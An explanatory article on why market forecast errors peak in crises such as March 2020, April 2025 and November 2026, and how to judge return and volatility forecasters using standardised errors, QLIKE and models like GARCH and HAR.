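# Why Market Forecasts Err Most in Crises, and How to Evaluate Forecasters Across Market Regimes

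## Forecasts, errors and the market crash of early 2020

Banks, funds and academic researchers forecast where the price of a share, a currency or a barrel of oil will go and how much it will fluctuate. Errors in both kinds of forecast are largest during short periods of market stress. The standard recent example is the crash of February to April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic spread through Europe and the United States and large American companies lost a third of their market value in under five weeks. Almost any forecaster's errors from those weeks look terrible, but that alone does not show that the forecaster did anything wrong.

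### Returns, volatility and the VIX

A return is the proportional change in a price over a period, here usually one day:

$$r_t = \frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}}$$

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed at 2,711.02 on Friday 13 March 2020 and at 2,386.13 the following Monday, a return of −12.0%.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of their typical size, and its square is the variance. If returns on different days are uncorrelated, their variances add, so volatility grows with the square root of time. A year has about 252 trading days, and √252 is roughly 16, so a daily volatility of 1% corresponds to an annual volatility of about 16%.

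Nobody observes volatility directly, and one daily return is a poor guide to it, since a price can swing all day and finish where it began. Researchers therefore use realized volatility, the square root of the summed squared returns within the day:

$$RV_t = \sum_i r_{t,i}^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{RV_t}$$

Suppose a share moves 0.1% up or down in each of the 78 five-minute intervals of a New York session. Realized variance is 78 × 0.001² = 0.000078 and realized volatility is 0.88%, even if the moves cancel and the day's return is zero. Five minutes is a compromise, because at much shorter intervals, trades that bounce between the buyers' price and the sellers' price start to look like volatility. Brini (2026) uses five-minute intervals in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* and puts the typical daily realized variance of an American share at about 0.00025,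 which is a volatility of 1.6% a day or 25% a year.

The VIX, by contrast, measures the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days, expressed as an annual percentage. The exchange operator Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500, which cost more when buyers expect larger moves. Dividing the VIX by 16 gives a daily figure, so a VIX of 16 corresponds to moves of about 1% a day. Option sellers also charge for bearing risk, so the VIX is not a pure forecast and is usually somewhat higher than the volatility that follows.

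### Why size is easier to forecast than direction

It helps to write tomorrow's return as

$$r_{t+1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_{t+1}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the return to expect given today's information, $\sigma_t^2$ is the conditional variance (the variance of the next return given that same information), and $z_{t+1}$ is a shock with mean zero and variance one. From here on $\sigma_t$ with a forecast date means this conditional quantity, which realized volatility only estimates after the fact. A return forecaster tries to estimate $\mu_t$, a volatility forecaster $\sigma_t$.

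For a broad share index, $\mu_t$ is a few hundredths of a percent a day, while $\sigma_t is around 1%. Competition keeps $\mu_t$ small because a trader who knew that prices would rise tomorrow would buy today, and the buying would use up most of the rise. Knowing that tomorrow will be turbulent offers no such simple trade in the shares themselves, so turbulence can stay predictable. Brini describes daily returns as close to white noise, a series whose past does not help in a linear forecast of its future. For realized variance, by contrast, the correlation between one day's value and the next day's averages 0.60 across 40 American shares from 2015 to early 2026, and the correlation between values 22 trading days apart is still about 0.10.

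Because the best return forecast is close to zero, its error is nearly the return itself. A forecaster who expected +0.03% for 16 March 2020 was wrong by 12 percentage points, and so was everyone else who gave a sensible number. Errors in volatility forecasts stay modest while volatility changes little from day to day, but become large on the day it jumps. These forecasts are also judged against an estimate of volatility, so some of their measured error comes from that estimate.

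### Errors and loss functions

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. A loss function turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Two summaries built on such penalties turn up in nearly every study, the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

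If a forecast's errors over five days are 1, −1, 1, −1 and −12 percentage points, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 16/5 = 3.2 and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is √(148/5) ≈ 5.4. Without the last day, both would be 1. The last day accounts for 75% of the total absolute error and 97% of the total squared error, which is why a few days in March 2020 can determine the RMSE of a study that covers years.

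Many researchers prefer to evaluate variance forecasts with QLIKE, a loss equal to $x - \ln x - 1$, where $x$ is the ratio of realized to forecast variance. The loss is zero when the two are equal, 0.31 when the forecast is half the realized variance, and 0.19 when it is double, so QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. These values are the same in calm and stressed markets because the loss depends only on the ratio.

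### Larger errors without worse forecasting

Suppose a forecaster must predict the payoff of a bet on a fair coin, where heads wins the stake and tails loses it. The best forecast is zero. With a stake of 1, the squared error is always 1. If the stake doubles, the squared error rises to 4 and the RMSE rises from 1 to 2, even though she still forecasts zero and nobody could do better.

Forecast difficulty is the expected loss of the best forecast possible with the available information. Excess error is the rest of a forecaster's expected loss, which a better model could remove. Predictability is the share of the outcome's variation that a forecast can explain. Studies often report it as an out-of-sample R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared loss to that of a simple benchmark, measured on data the forecaster had not seen. In the table, the benchmark is a forecast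 of zero.

| Coin and stake | Forecast | Expected squared loss | Difficulty | Excess error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, stake 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair, stake 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair, stake 2 | +1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −25% |
| 75% heads, stake 2 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 25% |

The third row shows a forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads three times in four. Her excess error is 1. At a stake of 1, the same belief would have led her to forecast +0.5, and her excess error would have been only 0.25. Even excess error can therefore quadruple while the forecaster's mistaken belief stays the same.

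In the last row, the coin is biased and the forecaster knows it. The expected loss is three times as large as in the first row, but predictability has also risen, from zero to 25%. Forecast errors can therefore rise in a crisis during the same weeks that the market becomes more predictable.

The coin example makes this look easier than it is, because its odds and stakes are known. Nobody can look up the difficulty of a given day in a market, so any attempt to split a real error record has to estimate it. The stakes may also change without warning. If they doubled, someone forecasting the size of the payoff would make a large error on the first doubled bet and, if she paid attention, none on the second.

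### The kinds of forecaster

**Linear models** forecast a return or a volatility as a weighted sum of known values, such as yesterday's return, an interest rate or the dividend yield. Least squares picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on past data. Linear models are easy to inspect, but they assume that the old weights still apply.

A **GARCH** (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) model calculates tomorrow's variance forecast from today's forecast and today's squared return, so one large move in either direction raises the forecast at once. In *Market Risk Measurement*, Lazar and Zhang (2020) used such a model to estimate the average loss in the worst 2.5% of ten-day periods for the FTSE 100, the index of large London-listed companies. The estimate rose to more than ten times its earlier level in March 2020 and fell back within a month.

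**HAR** (the heterogeneous autoregressive model) is a regression that forecasts volatility from three averages of its recent values, one for the latest day, one for the latest week and one for the latest month:

$$\hat{\sigma}_{\text{next day}} = c + b_d\,\sigma_{\text{day}} + b_w\,\sigma_{\text{week}} + b_m\,\sigma_{\text{month}}$$

The volatilities on the right-hand side are realized volatilities. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the daily, weekly and monthly volatilities and a constant of 0.1, a long calm at 1% a day gives a forecast of 1%. If volatility then jumps to 5% for one day, the weekly average rises to 1.8%, the monthly average to 1.18%, and the next forecast to 2.9%, still far below 5%. Log-HAR applies the same method to the logarithms of volatility, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and then converts the result back into a volatility.

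Neural networks and other machine-learning forecasters, such as ensembles of decision trees, fit a flexible rule to data instead of fixing its form in advance. Their record in forecasting volatility is mixed. Brini cites work by Christensen and colleagues in which machine learning beat the HAR family of models, mostly at longer horizons. Brini also cites work by Branco and colleagues in which simple linear models were hard to beat once the tests allowed for the number of comparisons.

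**Time series foundation models** are neural networks pretrained on huge collections of series from weather, energy, retail and transport. They can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Brini compared nine of them with eight econometric models in forecasting the realized volatility of 50 shares, currencies and futures. Six of the nine failed to beat Log-HAR at any horizon. The smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, beat it at all three horizons, though its average QLIKE loss one day ahead was only 1.6% lower.

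### February to April 2020

The S&P 500 set a record close on 19 February 2020. It then fell 20% from its high faster than ever before, taking only 16 sessions according to *Current Stock Volatility Unheard Of*, an article on ETF.com. The article also reports that over eight sessions in March, trading was halted four times for 15 minutes each, and the index closed down 7.6% or more three times.

| Date (2020) | S&P 500 close | Change since 19 February | VIX close |
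|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 3,386.15 | | 14.4 |
| 12 March | 2,480.64 | −26.7% | 75.47 |
| 16 March | 2,386.13 | −29.5% | 82.69 |
| 23 March | 2,237.40 | −33.9% | 61.59 |
| 30 April | 2,912.43 | −14.0% | 34.15 |

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. On 16 March the S&P 500 had its worst day since 1987 and the VIX closed at a record 82.69, above the 80.86 of 20 November 2008. Bloomberg's *stock market volatility tops financial crisis with vix at record* notes that the record is for closing values only, since the VIX had reached 89.53 during trading on 24 October 2008. Egan (2020), in *Market volatility spikes to record high, taking out 2008 crisis peak*, misprints the 16 March close as 86.69. The 43% rise reported there, from the previous close of 57.83, gives 82.7. SIFMA's *The VIX's Wild Ride* (2020), from the American securities industry's trade association,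 puts the peaks of 1998 and 2002 at about 45.

On Sunday 15 March, the US Federal Reserve cut its policy rate to almost zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of Treasury and mortgage bonds. Shares fell 12% the next day, while funds short of cash were selling whatever they could. On 23 March, the Federal Reserve dropped the limit on its purchases and announced that it would also support the corporate bond market. The S&P 500 made its closing low that day and gained 9.4% the next. President Trump signed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion on 27 March. Most accounts credit the 23 March announcement with ending the worst of the crash, and the timing fits, but Congress was nearing agreement on the relief package in the same days, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using share prices alone.

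The dates of "the crash" depend on the series and the market used to define them. The VIX peaked a week before share prices reached their low. On 20 April, when shares were well into their recovery, the May contract for American crude oil fell from $18.27 to −$37.63 a barrel, a calculated return of −306%.

### April 2025 and November 2026

Two later episodes were smaller, and each had a different trigger. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most countries, and on 4 April China retaliated with a 34% tariff on American goods. The S&P 500 lost 10.5% over 3 and 4 April. Cboe's *VIX® Index Attribution of Notable Tail Events* (2025) gives a loss of 7% for 4 April alone, but the closing prices give 6.0%. The VIX rose from 30.02 to 45.31 that day, one of the ten largest one-day rises in Macroption's *VIX All-Time Highs and Biggest Spikes*. On 9 April the president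 paused most of the tariffs and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

The sell-off of November 2026 began in technology shares. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had raised fears that data centres would be built more slowly. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 closed lower. The S&P 500 fell another 3.7% on 20 November, according to the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The closing figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) imply that the Nasdaq closed on 20 November 18% below its record of 6 October. It regained 4.3% in the next three sessions.

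The market fell 12% on 16 March 2020 and 4.4% on 5 November 2026, but the 2026 fall was larger relative to what option prices had implied the evening before. In 2020 the VIX had closed at 57.83 the previous session, which corresponds to a daily move of about 3.6%, so the fall was 3.3 times the implied move. In 2026 the VIX started the day at 16.61 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*), which corresponds to about 1.05% a day, so the fall was 4.2 times the implied move. The comparison is rough because the VIX covers 30 days, not one. A return forecaster made a much bigger error on the day in 2020, but a volatility forecaster who relied on the VIX made the larger proportional error on the day in 2026.

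## Measuring how far errors rise and how much is larger price moves

Whether a forecaster's errors "tripled in the crash" depends on the baseline, and the same errors can be said to have only doubled if a different one is used. It is best to settle the baseline first for return forecasts, where the arithmetic is simple.

### Return errors by regime

Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, forecast next-day returns on six American exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. SPY follows the S&P 500, QQQ the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, XLE oil and gas companies, XLU utilities, ICLN clean energy and TAN solar companies. The data run from January 2010 to November 2023. The models trained on the first 2,501 days, then forecast the next 999 one at a time, with the training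 sample growing by a day for each forecast.

The paper's benchmark is a vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts each fund's return from the recent returns of all six. The paper reports errors about a third lower for its own proposal, a hybrid with a neural network. For SPY, the benchmark's RMSE is 0.0144, or 1.44% in return terms, over all 999 days, compared with 3.01% in the 104 days of the COVID regime and 0.93% in the 380 days of the recovery. Judging by the day counts, the COVID regime runs from February to June 2020 and the recovery from July 2020 to December 2021. The 104 days therefore include the calm weeks before the market peaked on 19 February and much of the rebound, so errors during the crash itself must have been larger than 3.01%.

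RMSE figures do not add up across periods, but squared errors do. Multiplying the number of days by the square of the RMSE gives the total squared error:

$$104 \times 0.0301^2 = 0.094, \qquad 999 \times 0.0144^2 = 0.207$$

The regime's 104 days are about 10% of all days but account for about 45% of SPY's squared error. On 16 March 2020 alone, when the index fell 12%, a forecast near zero would have added roughly 0.014, which is a seventh of the regime's total and 7% of the total for all four years. Absolute error is less concentrated, with the same 104 days accounting for 22% of it.

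The full sample is a poor baseline because it includes the crisis. The RMSE during the COVID crisis is 2.1 times the RMSE over all 999 days. Excluding the crisis leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.113 over 895 days, which gives an RMSE of 1.12% and raises the ratio to 2.7. The ratio is 3.2 when the baseline is the recovery alone.

The understatement gets worse as the crisis gets worse. Let $p$ be the crisis's share of the days and $R$ the ratio of its mean squared error to that of the other days. Then

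$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{crisis}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{full}}} = \frac{R}{pR + 1 - p} < \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p$ at 10.4%, the RMSE in the crisis cannot exceed 3.1 times the full-sample RMSE. Even if errors in the crisis had been ten times as large as on other days, this comparison would have shown only a threefold rise.

The same calculation for all six funds gives quite different answers.

| Fund | RMSE, all 999 days | RMSE, COVID regime | RMSE, other 895 days | COVID ÷ other | COVID share of squared error |
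|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPY (S&P 500) | 1.44% | 3.01% | 1.12% | 2.7 | 45% |
| QQQ (Nasdaq-100) | 1.72% | 2.98% | 1.51% | 2.0 | 31% |
| XLE (oil and gas) | 2.55% | 5.27% | 2.01% | 2.6 | 44% |
| XLU (utilities) | 1.59% | 3.52% | 1.18% | 3.0 | 51% |
| ICLN (clean energy) | 2.23% | 3.77% | 1.97% | 1.9 | 30% |
| TAN (solar) | 2.97% | 4.50% | 2.74% | 1.6 | 24% |

Errors rose proportionally most for utilities, which investors usually hold for their steadiness, and least for solar companies, whose errors were already large in normal times. A forecaster who covers utilities will therefore look worse on the ratio of crisis errors to normal errors than one who covers solar companies, even though the solar errors were larger in the crisis too.

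Regimes can also overlap. The paper has two more, an energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (215 days) and a period of rising interest rates (481 days). The four regimes total 1,180 days, more than the whole test. The counts are consistent with the energy shock falling entirely within the period of rising rates. Adding up the regimes' shares of squared error would then count most of 2022 twice.

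The same comparison includes a support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve to past data, and a recurrent neural network. Both use methods very different from the benchmark's. Their RMSEs for SPY in the COVID regime are 2.96% and 3.00%, against the benchmark's 3.01%. Such similar errors from different methods suggest that most of the error came from the market.

### Why return errors follow volatility

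The reason lies in the return equation. If a forecaster predicts $f_t$ and the return is $\mu_t + \sigma_t z_{t+1}$, the error is

$$e_{t+1} = (\mu_t - f_t) + \sigma_t z_{t+1}$$

Squaring this gives three terms. The cross term, $2(\mu_t - f_t)\sigma_t z_{t+1}$, has an expected value of zero, because the shock $z_{t+1}$ has mean zero and everything else in the term is already fixed when the forecaster commits to $f_t$. The shock's variance is one, so what remains is

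$$\mathbb{E}_t[e_{t+1}^2] = \sigma_t^2 + (f_t - \mu_t)^2$$

The first term, the conditional variance, is the forecast difficulty under squared error. The second term, the squared gap between the forecast and the true conditional mean, is the excess error. This split is exact for squared error but does not hold for absolute error.

For daily returns, the first term is far larger. Gnandi and colleagues' descriptive statistics give SPY a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.93%. These statistics exclude the 2020 crash (SPY's worst day in them is −6.7%). If the true mean were always 0.05%, a forecaster who always predicted zero would raise the expected squared error by (0.05/0.93)², or about 0.3%.

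A near tripling of volatility is a much more plausible explanation than worse forecasts for the rise in RMSE to 3.01% in the COVID regime. True mean returns vary from day to day and can't be observed, but if volatility had stayed at 1.12%, the gap between the forecast and the true mean would have to be √(3.01² − 1.12²), or about 2.8 percentage points, on a typical day. Because the benchmark forecast returns near zero, the true expected return of one of the most heavily traded funds in the world would regularly have to be 2.8% a day or more, up or down. With volatility at 3% and a gap of 0.3 points, the RMSE is 3.015%, so return errors track volatility almost one for one.

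The split can't be checked directly in a market, where the true conditional mean and variance are unknown. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, checked it on simulated series, for which they knew both. In one control, they doubled the standard deviation of the random shocks from 0.2 to 0.4 and left the predictable part unchanged. The variance rose by 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12, and the gap between the forecast and the conditional mean accounted for only 0.2% of the rise in expected squared error. In another control, they withheld the latest observation from the forecasting model. The variance did not change, so the gap accounted for the whole rise.

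They also divide the gap itself:

$$\mathbb{E}(f - \mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\mu - \mu^G)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\mu^G - f)^2$$

Here $\mu^G$ is the best forecast anyone could make from the information the forecaster had. The first part is the error from missing information, and the second is the error from using the available information badly. A model whose latest input was the close of Friday 13 March 2020 could not take the Federal Reserve's Sunday rate cut into account on Monday. Whether this should count against the model depends on whether its users could have given it the news.

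Excess error can also grow while the underlying mistake stays the same, as in the coin example. If a model's coefficient on yesterday's return is off by 0.1, the squared gap is 100 times as large after a 10% move as after a 1% move.

### Dividing errors by forecast volatility

Dividing each error by a volatility forecast for the same day removes the effect of larger moves from both terms:

$$u_{t+1} = \frac{e_{t+1}}{\hat{\sigma}_t}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_t[u_{t+1}^2] = \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (f_t - \mu_t)^2}{\hat{\sigma}_t^2}$$

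If the volatility forecast is right and the return forecast is close to the true mean, the average of $u^2$ should be close to one in any regime. The volatility forecast can come from GARCH, HAR or the previous evening's VIX divided by 16.

The volatility estimate has to use only data from before the return, because including the day's own large move raises the estimate and shrinks the standardised error. For example, if prices move 1% a day for 21 days and then fall 12%, the standardised error is 12 when measured against the earlier volatility of 1%, but only 4.4 when measured against the 2.7% volatility of all 22 days.

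The return and the volatility measure also have to cover the same hours. Realized volatility usually covers only the trading session, while a close-to-close return also includes the overnight move. If a quarter of the variance arises overnight, a perfect forecast of session volatility will produce standardized errors of about 1.15.

In an invented week of stress, the return forecast is zero every day. In the calm weeks before, the forecast volatility and the RMSE were both 1%.

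| Day | Forecast volatility | Return | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0% | −4.0% | −4.0 |
| Tuesday | 2.5% | +3.0% | +1.2 |
| Wednesday | 3.5% | −5.0% | −1.4 |
| Thursday | 4.0% | +2.0% | +0.5 |
| Friday | 4.0% | −3.5% | −0.9 |

The RMSE for the week is 3.64%, a 3.6-fold rise. Two reasonable ways to summarise how much of this rise the volatility forecasts anticipated give different results. The average squared error is 13.25 and the average forecast variance is 10.3, so the errors were only 13% larger than forecast (√(13.25/10.3) = 1.13). But the root mean square of the standardised errors in the last column is 2.0, twice what it should be. The first summary gives most weight to days with high forecast volatility, while the second weights all days equally, so Monday dominates it. Without Monday, the second summary falls to 1.06. Both are worth reporting, since a large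 difference between them usually points to a few days on which volatility jumped before the forecasts adjusted.

A standardised error near one means that the errors were about as large as the volatility forecast implied. If it stays near one in both calm and stress while the raw RMSE triples, larger price moves account for the rise. A value near one is not evidence of skill, because a forecast of zero every day also scores about one. The test is also imprecise. Over 104 days, the average of $u^2$ has a standard error of √(2/104), or 0.14, even with normally distributed shocks. The test could therefore easily miss a return forecaster whose mistakes added 10% to the squared error, which is a lot for daily returns.

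Overestimating volatility can also offset errors in the return forecast. If $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is 20% too high, as it may well be when it comes from the VIX, a perfect return forecast scores 0.83. A forecast that scores one then has excess error equal to 44% of the true variance.

A score well above one can come from a bad return forecast or a bad volatility forecast. The simplest way to tell which is to standardise the errors of a zero forecast with the same volatilities. If the zero forecast also scores 2.0, as it does in the invented week, the volatility forecast is the problem. Zero forecasts also had large standardised errors on two real crash days. On 4 April 2025, the previous VIX close of 30.02 implied a move of about 1.9%, but the S&P 500 fell 6.0%, a standardised error of 3.2. The figure for 16 March 2020 was almost the same, at 3.3, although the raw error was twice as large. Both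 days were chosen because they were extreme, so they don't show the average error for their episodes.

Standardised errors can fall while raw errors rise. Lin and colleagues ran 24 forecasting methods on simulated series before and after strengthening a feedback from outliers to variance. For 19 methods, the mean squared error rose and the standardised error fell. They could divide by the true variance because the series were simulated, but with real data an evaluator has to divide by a forecast of the variance, which may itself fail at the start of a crisis.

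### Two losses for volatility forecasts

For a volatility forecaster, the size of price moves is the thing to predict, so dividing by forecast volatility would make no sense. The choice of loss function does the corresponding job. Mean squared error on the volatility scale is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(\sigma_t - \hat{\sigma}_t)^2$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the realized volatility of the day and $\hat{\sigma}_t$ the forecast of it. QLIKE, as before, averages $x - \ln x - 1$, with $x = \sigma_t^2/\hat{\sigma}_t^2$. If every volatility and every forecast becomes four times as large, the MSE becomes 16 times as large and QLIKE does not change. A forecast of 1% on a day that turns out at 1.25% has a squared error of 0.0625, and a forecast of 4% on a day at 5% has a squared error of 1. The QLIKE loss is 0.116 both times.

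QLIKE still rises if the percentage errors in volatility forecasts grow. Suppose the ratio of realized to forecast variance averages one, so that the forecast is right on average, and the logarithm of that ratio is normally distributed with variance $s^2$. The logarithm must then average $-s^2/2$, which makes the expected QLIKE exactly $s^2/2$. This formula can roughly convert published QLIKE values into percentage errors. A QLIKE of 0.2 corresponds to $s = 0.63$, or a typical miss of about 37% in volatility.

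QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high, which matters most at the start of a crisis. If the forecast is 1% and volatility turns out to be 5%, the QLIKE loss is 20.8. If the forecast is 5% and volatility turns out to be 1%, the loss is 2.3. Missing the start of a crisis therefore produces a loss about nine times as large as missing its end.

### Volatility forecasts before and after March 2020

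Brini's comparison of 17 volatility models also reports both losses before and after 1 March 2020. Brini refitted the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days. The models forecast volatility for a single day that is one, five or 22 trading days ahead. These are the results for Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets.

| Horizon | MSE before (×10⁻⁶) | MSE from March 2020 (×10⁻⁶) | QLIKE before | QLIKE from March 2020 |
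|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18.9 | 38.0 | 0.205 | 0.192 |
| 5 days | 26.0 | 54.8 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| 22 days | 30.8 | 77.5 | 0.353 | 0.548 |

For one-day-ahead forecasts, the MSE doubles while QLIKE falls by 6%. Log-HAR did slightly better in the later period relative to the volatility it had to forecast, but a reader who saw only the MSE would conclude that the model had broken down after the pandemic began.

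The comparison also doesn't show that the crash was easy to forecast, because the later period runs to 30 January 2026 and is mostly not a crisis. For the shares, March 2020 accounts for only 22 of nearly 1,500 trading days in that period. If the one-day QLIKE in that month had been 1.0, about five times its usual level, the average for the whole period would have been only 0.012 higher. The earlier period is short for the shares, covering little more than the year from early 2019, because their data start in 2015 and the first 1,000 days are used for fitting.

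At the 22-day horizon, QLIKE rises by 55%. This is probably because of when the forecasts were made, since the higher level of volatility cannot explain it. The 22-day forecast for 16 March 2020 was made on 12 February, when markets were calm. Of the 22 such forecasts for days in March, 15 were made on or before 19 February. If volatility turned out to be five times the forecast, each would have produced a QLIKE loss of 20.8. About 14 losses of that size would be enough to produce the entire rise of 0.195 in the period's average. This problem affects one-day forecasts much less, because the model can use the previous day's volatility. A few weeks around March 2020 could therefore account for the whole rise, although this arithmetic does not prove that they did.

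Comparing models gives some idea of how much of a rise is excess error. If all models get worse together, the most likely cause is a harder task, but if some fall behind, those models have a problem of their own. Brini finds that after March 2020, the spread of QLIKE ratios to Log-HAR across the 17 models doubles for one-day-ahead forecasts and nearly triples for five-day-ahead forecasts. Five models account for the increase. They are two foundation models, Lag-Llama and Toto, and three versions of HAR with additional inputs, such as separate measures of price jumps or of upward and downward moves. The other twelve stay at least as close together as before.

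The three extended HAR models had been among the best. One of them, HARQ, had a one-day QLIKE 3% below Log-HAR's before March 2020 and 29% above it afterwards. Brini attributes this to the models' additional inputs, which are themselves estimated from five-minute returns and get noisier when volatility is high. This problem is specific to these models, and a forecaster could have avoided it by using plain HAR.

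The agreement among the other twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them forecast an asset's volatility only from its own past volatility. If option prices or news would have improved the forecasts, a forecaster who used them could have avoided some of the error that all twelve share.

### The worst single days

Averages over years hide the days on which forecasts failed. Boetti and Nunes (2026), in *Network Time Series Models for Multivariate Volatility Forecasting*, plot daily errors for ten stock indices: four from the United States, two from Europe and four from Asia. Their model extends HAR by also using the recent volatility of linked indices to forecast each index. They forecast from mid-2017 to the start of 2022, fitting the model for each forecast to the previous 1,000 days.

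They measure errors in the logarithm of realized variance, so, as with QLIKE, higher volatility does not by itself enlarge them. Their best model's average absolute error one day ahead is 0.432. Since volatility is the square root of variance, that is a typical error of about 24% in volatility.

The largest one-day error came on 12 March 2020, the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. American shares fell further on 16 March, but the error is an average over ten indices on three continents. By the 16th, the models' inputs also already included several days of extreme volatility, so even a larger price move could produce a proportionally smaller error.

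Other spikes came in February 2018, in the last quarter of that year, and between November 2020 and January 2021. One was on 27 January 2021, during the surge in the share price of the video game retailer GameStop. That day would barely stand out in a ranking by raw return errors. For forecasts 22 and 44 days ahead, the first wave of the pandemic dominates the whole record, which fits the jump in Log-HAR's 22-day QLIKE.

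The data on these daily errors end in January 2022, and records that isolate the later episodes are hard to find. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025) applies machine learning to stock market volatility around the tariff announcements. Brini's data include April 2025, but only as part of an average over almost six years, which one bad month would barely change. Judging a volatility forecaster on that episode requires the daily forecasts and their issue dates.

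## Volatility clustering and sudden jumps in uncertainty

The S&P 500 never rose or fell by more than 2.5% in a day in 2017, but it did so on 18 of the 22 trading days between 24 February and 24 March 2020. Anyone who forecast a return near zero every day therefore made large errors for weeks. Large moves tend to come in runs, which economists call volatility clustering.

### Why large errors come in runs

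The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot noted in 1963 that large price changes tend to follow large ones, "of either sign", and small changes tend to follow small ones. Bollerslev (2023) points out in *The story of GARCH* that the remark comes in the last section of a paper about the overall distribution of price changes.

Engle (2004), in *Risk and Volatility*, showed volatility clustering in daily S&P 500 returns from 1990 to 2003. He correlated each day's return with the returns of earlier days, and almost none of the correlations exceeded 0.033 in either direction, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When he squared the returns, which removes their sign but keeps their size, every correlation was positive and above the threshold.

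Both results fit a return of the form $\sigma_t z_{t+1}$, in which the shock $z_{t+1}$ is equally likely to be positive or negative each day, regardless of past returns, while the volatility $\sigma_t$ changes slowly. A 4% fall therefore doesn't help predict whether the market will rise or fall the next day, but it makes another move of several percent more likely.

In Engle's explanation, prices move when news arrives, and news matters more at some times than at others. An invention moves a firm's share price more when the firm is close to bankruptcy, so volatility stays higher through a recession. Wars, summits and elections bring weeks or months of frequent news. Over periods of days or minutes, traders who are unsure how to value news watch each other trade and revise their valuations.

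Volatility clustering explains why large errors in return forecasts come in runs, but it also makes volatility predictable, so it can't explain why volatility forecasts fail. Those forecasts fail when volatility changes faster than its recent past suggested, as it did in March 2020. If volatility always changed slowly, the previous day's value would have been a good forecast even then.

### A jump in volatility, day by day

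In 1982 Engle published ARCH, a model that forecasts the variance as a weighted average of past squared errors, and applied it to British inflation. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, let past variances enter the formula as well. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), is

$$\hat{\sigma}_t^2 = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta \hat{\sigma}_{t-1}^2$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$ is the forecast made on the evening of day $t$ for the next day. Take ω = 0.02, α = 0.10 and β = 0.88, with returns in percent. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β) = 1, a volatility of 1% a day. The new forecast is then a weighted average of three numbers, with a weight of 2% on the long-run variance, 88% on the previous forecast and 10% on the latest squared return.

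Engle gives the example of a trader who knows that long-run volatility is 1%, forecast 2% yesterday and saw an unexpected return of 3% today. With the weights above, the trader's next variance forecast is 0.02 × 1 + 0.88 × 4 + 0.10 × 9 = 4.44, which corresponds to a volatility of 2.1%.

Now suppose that volatility has been 1% for a long time and jumps to 4%, so that the true variance goes from 1 to 16. Squared returns now average 16, and the forecast after one day is on average 0.02 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.88 × 1 = 2.5. After $n$ days it is

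$$13.5 - 12.5 \times 0.88^n$$

which gives 6.9 after five days and 10.0 after ten. The forecast never reaches 16, however long the stress lasts, because the model keeps giving some weight to a long-run variance of 1.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if volatility returns to 1% after ten days of stress. For simplicity, the QLIKE losses use the average forecast and assume that realized variance equals the true variance.

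| Days since the change | Forecast variance, truth 16 | QLIKE | Forecast variance, truth 1 | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0.48 | 5.8 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.12 |

Forecasts are too low at the onset of stress and too high in the aftermath. Losses over the first ten days of stress total about 21, with 59% of that on the first day. Over the first ten days of the aftermath, they total about 10, with only 14% on the first day. Part of the difference comes from the loss function, which assigns a loss of 12.2 to a forecast of 1 when the true value is 16, but only 1.8 to a forecast of 16 when the true value is 1.

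An evaluation that starts a week into a crisis therefore leaves out most of the forecast loss. Averaging signed errors over the whole episode can make a slow model look unbiased, because the errors from forecasts that were too low in March and too high in May can cancel out.

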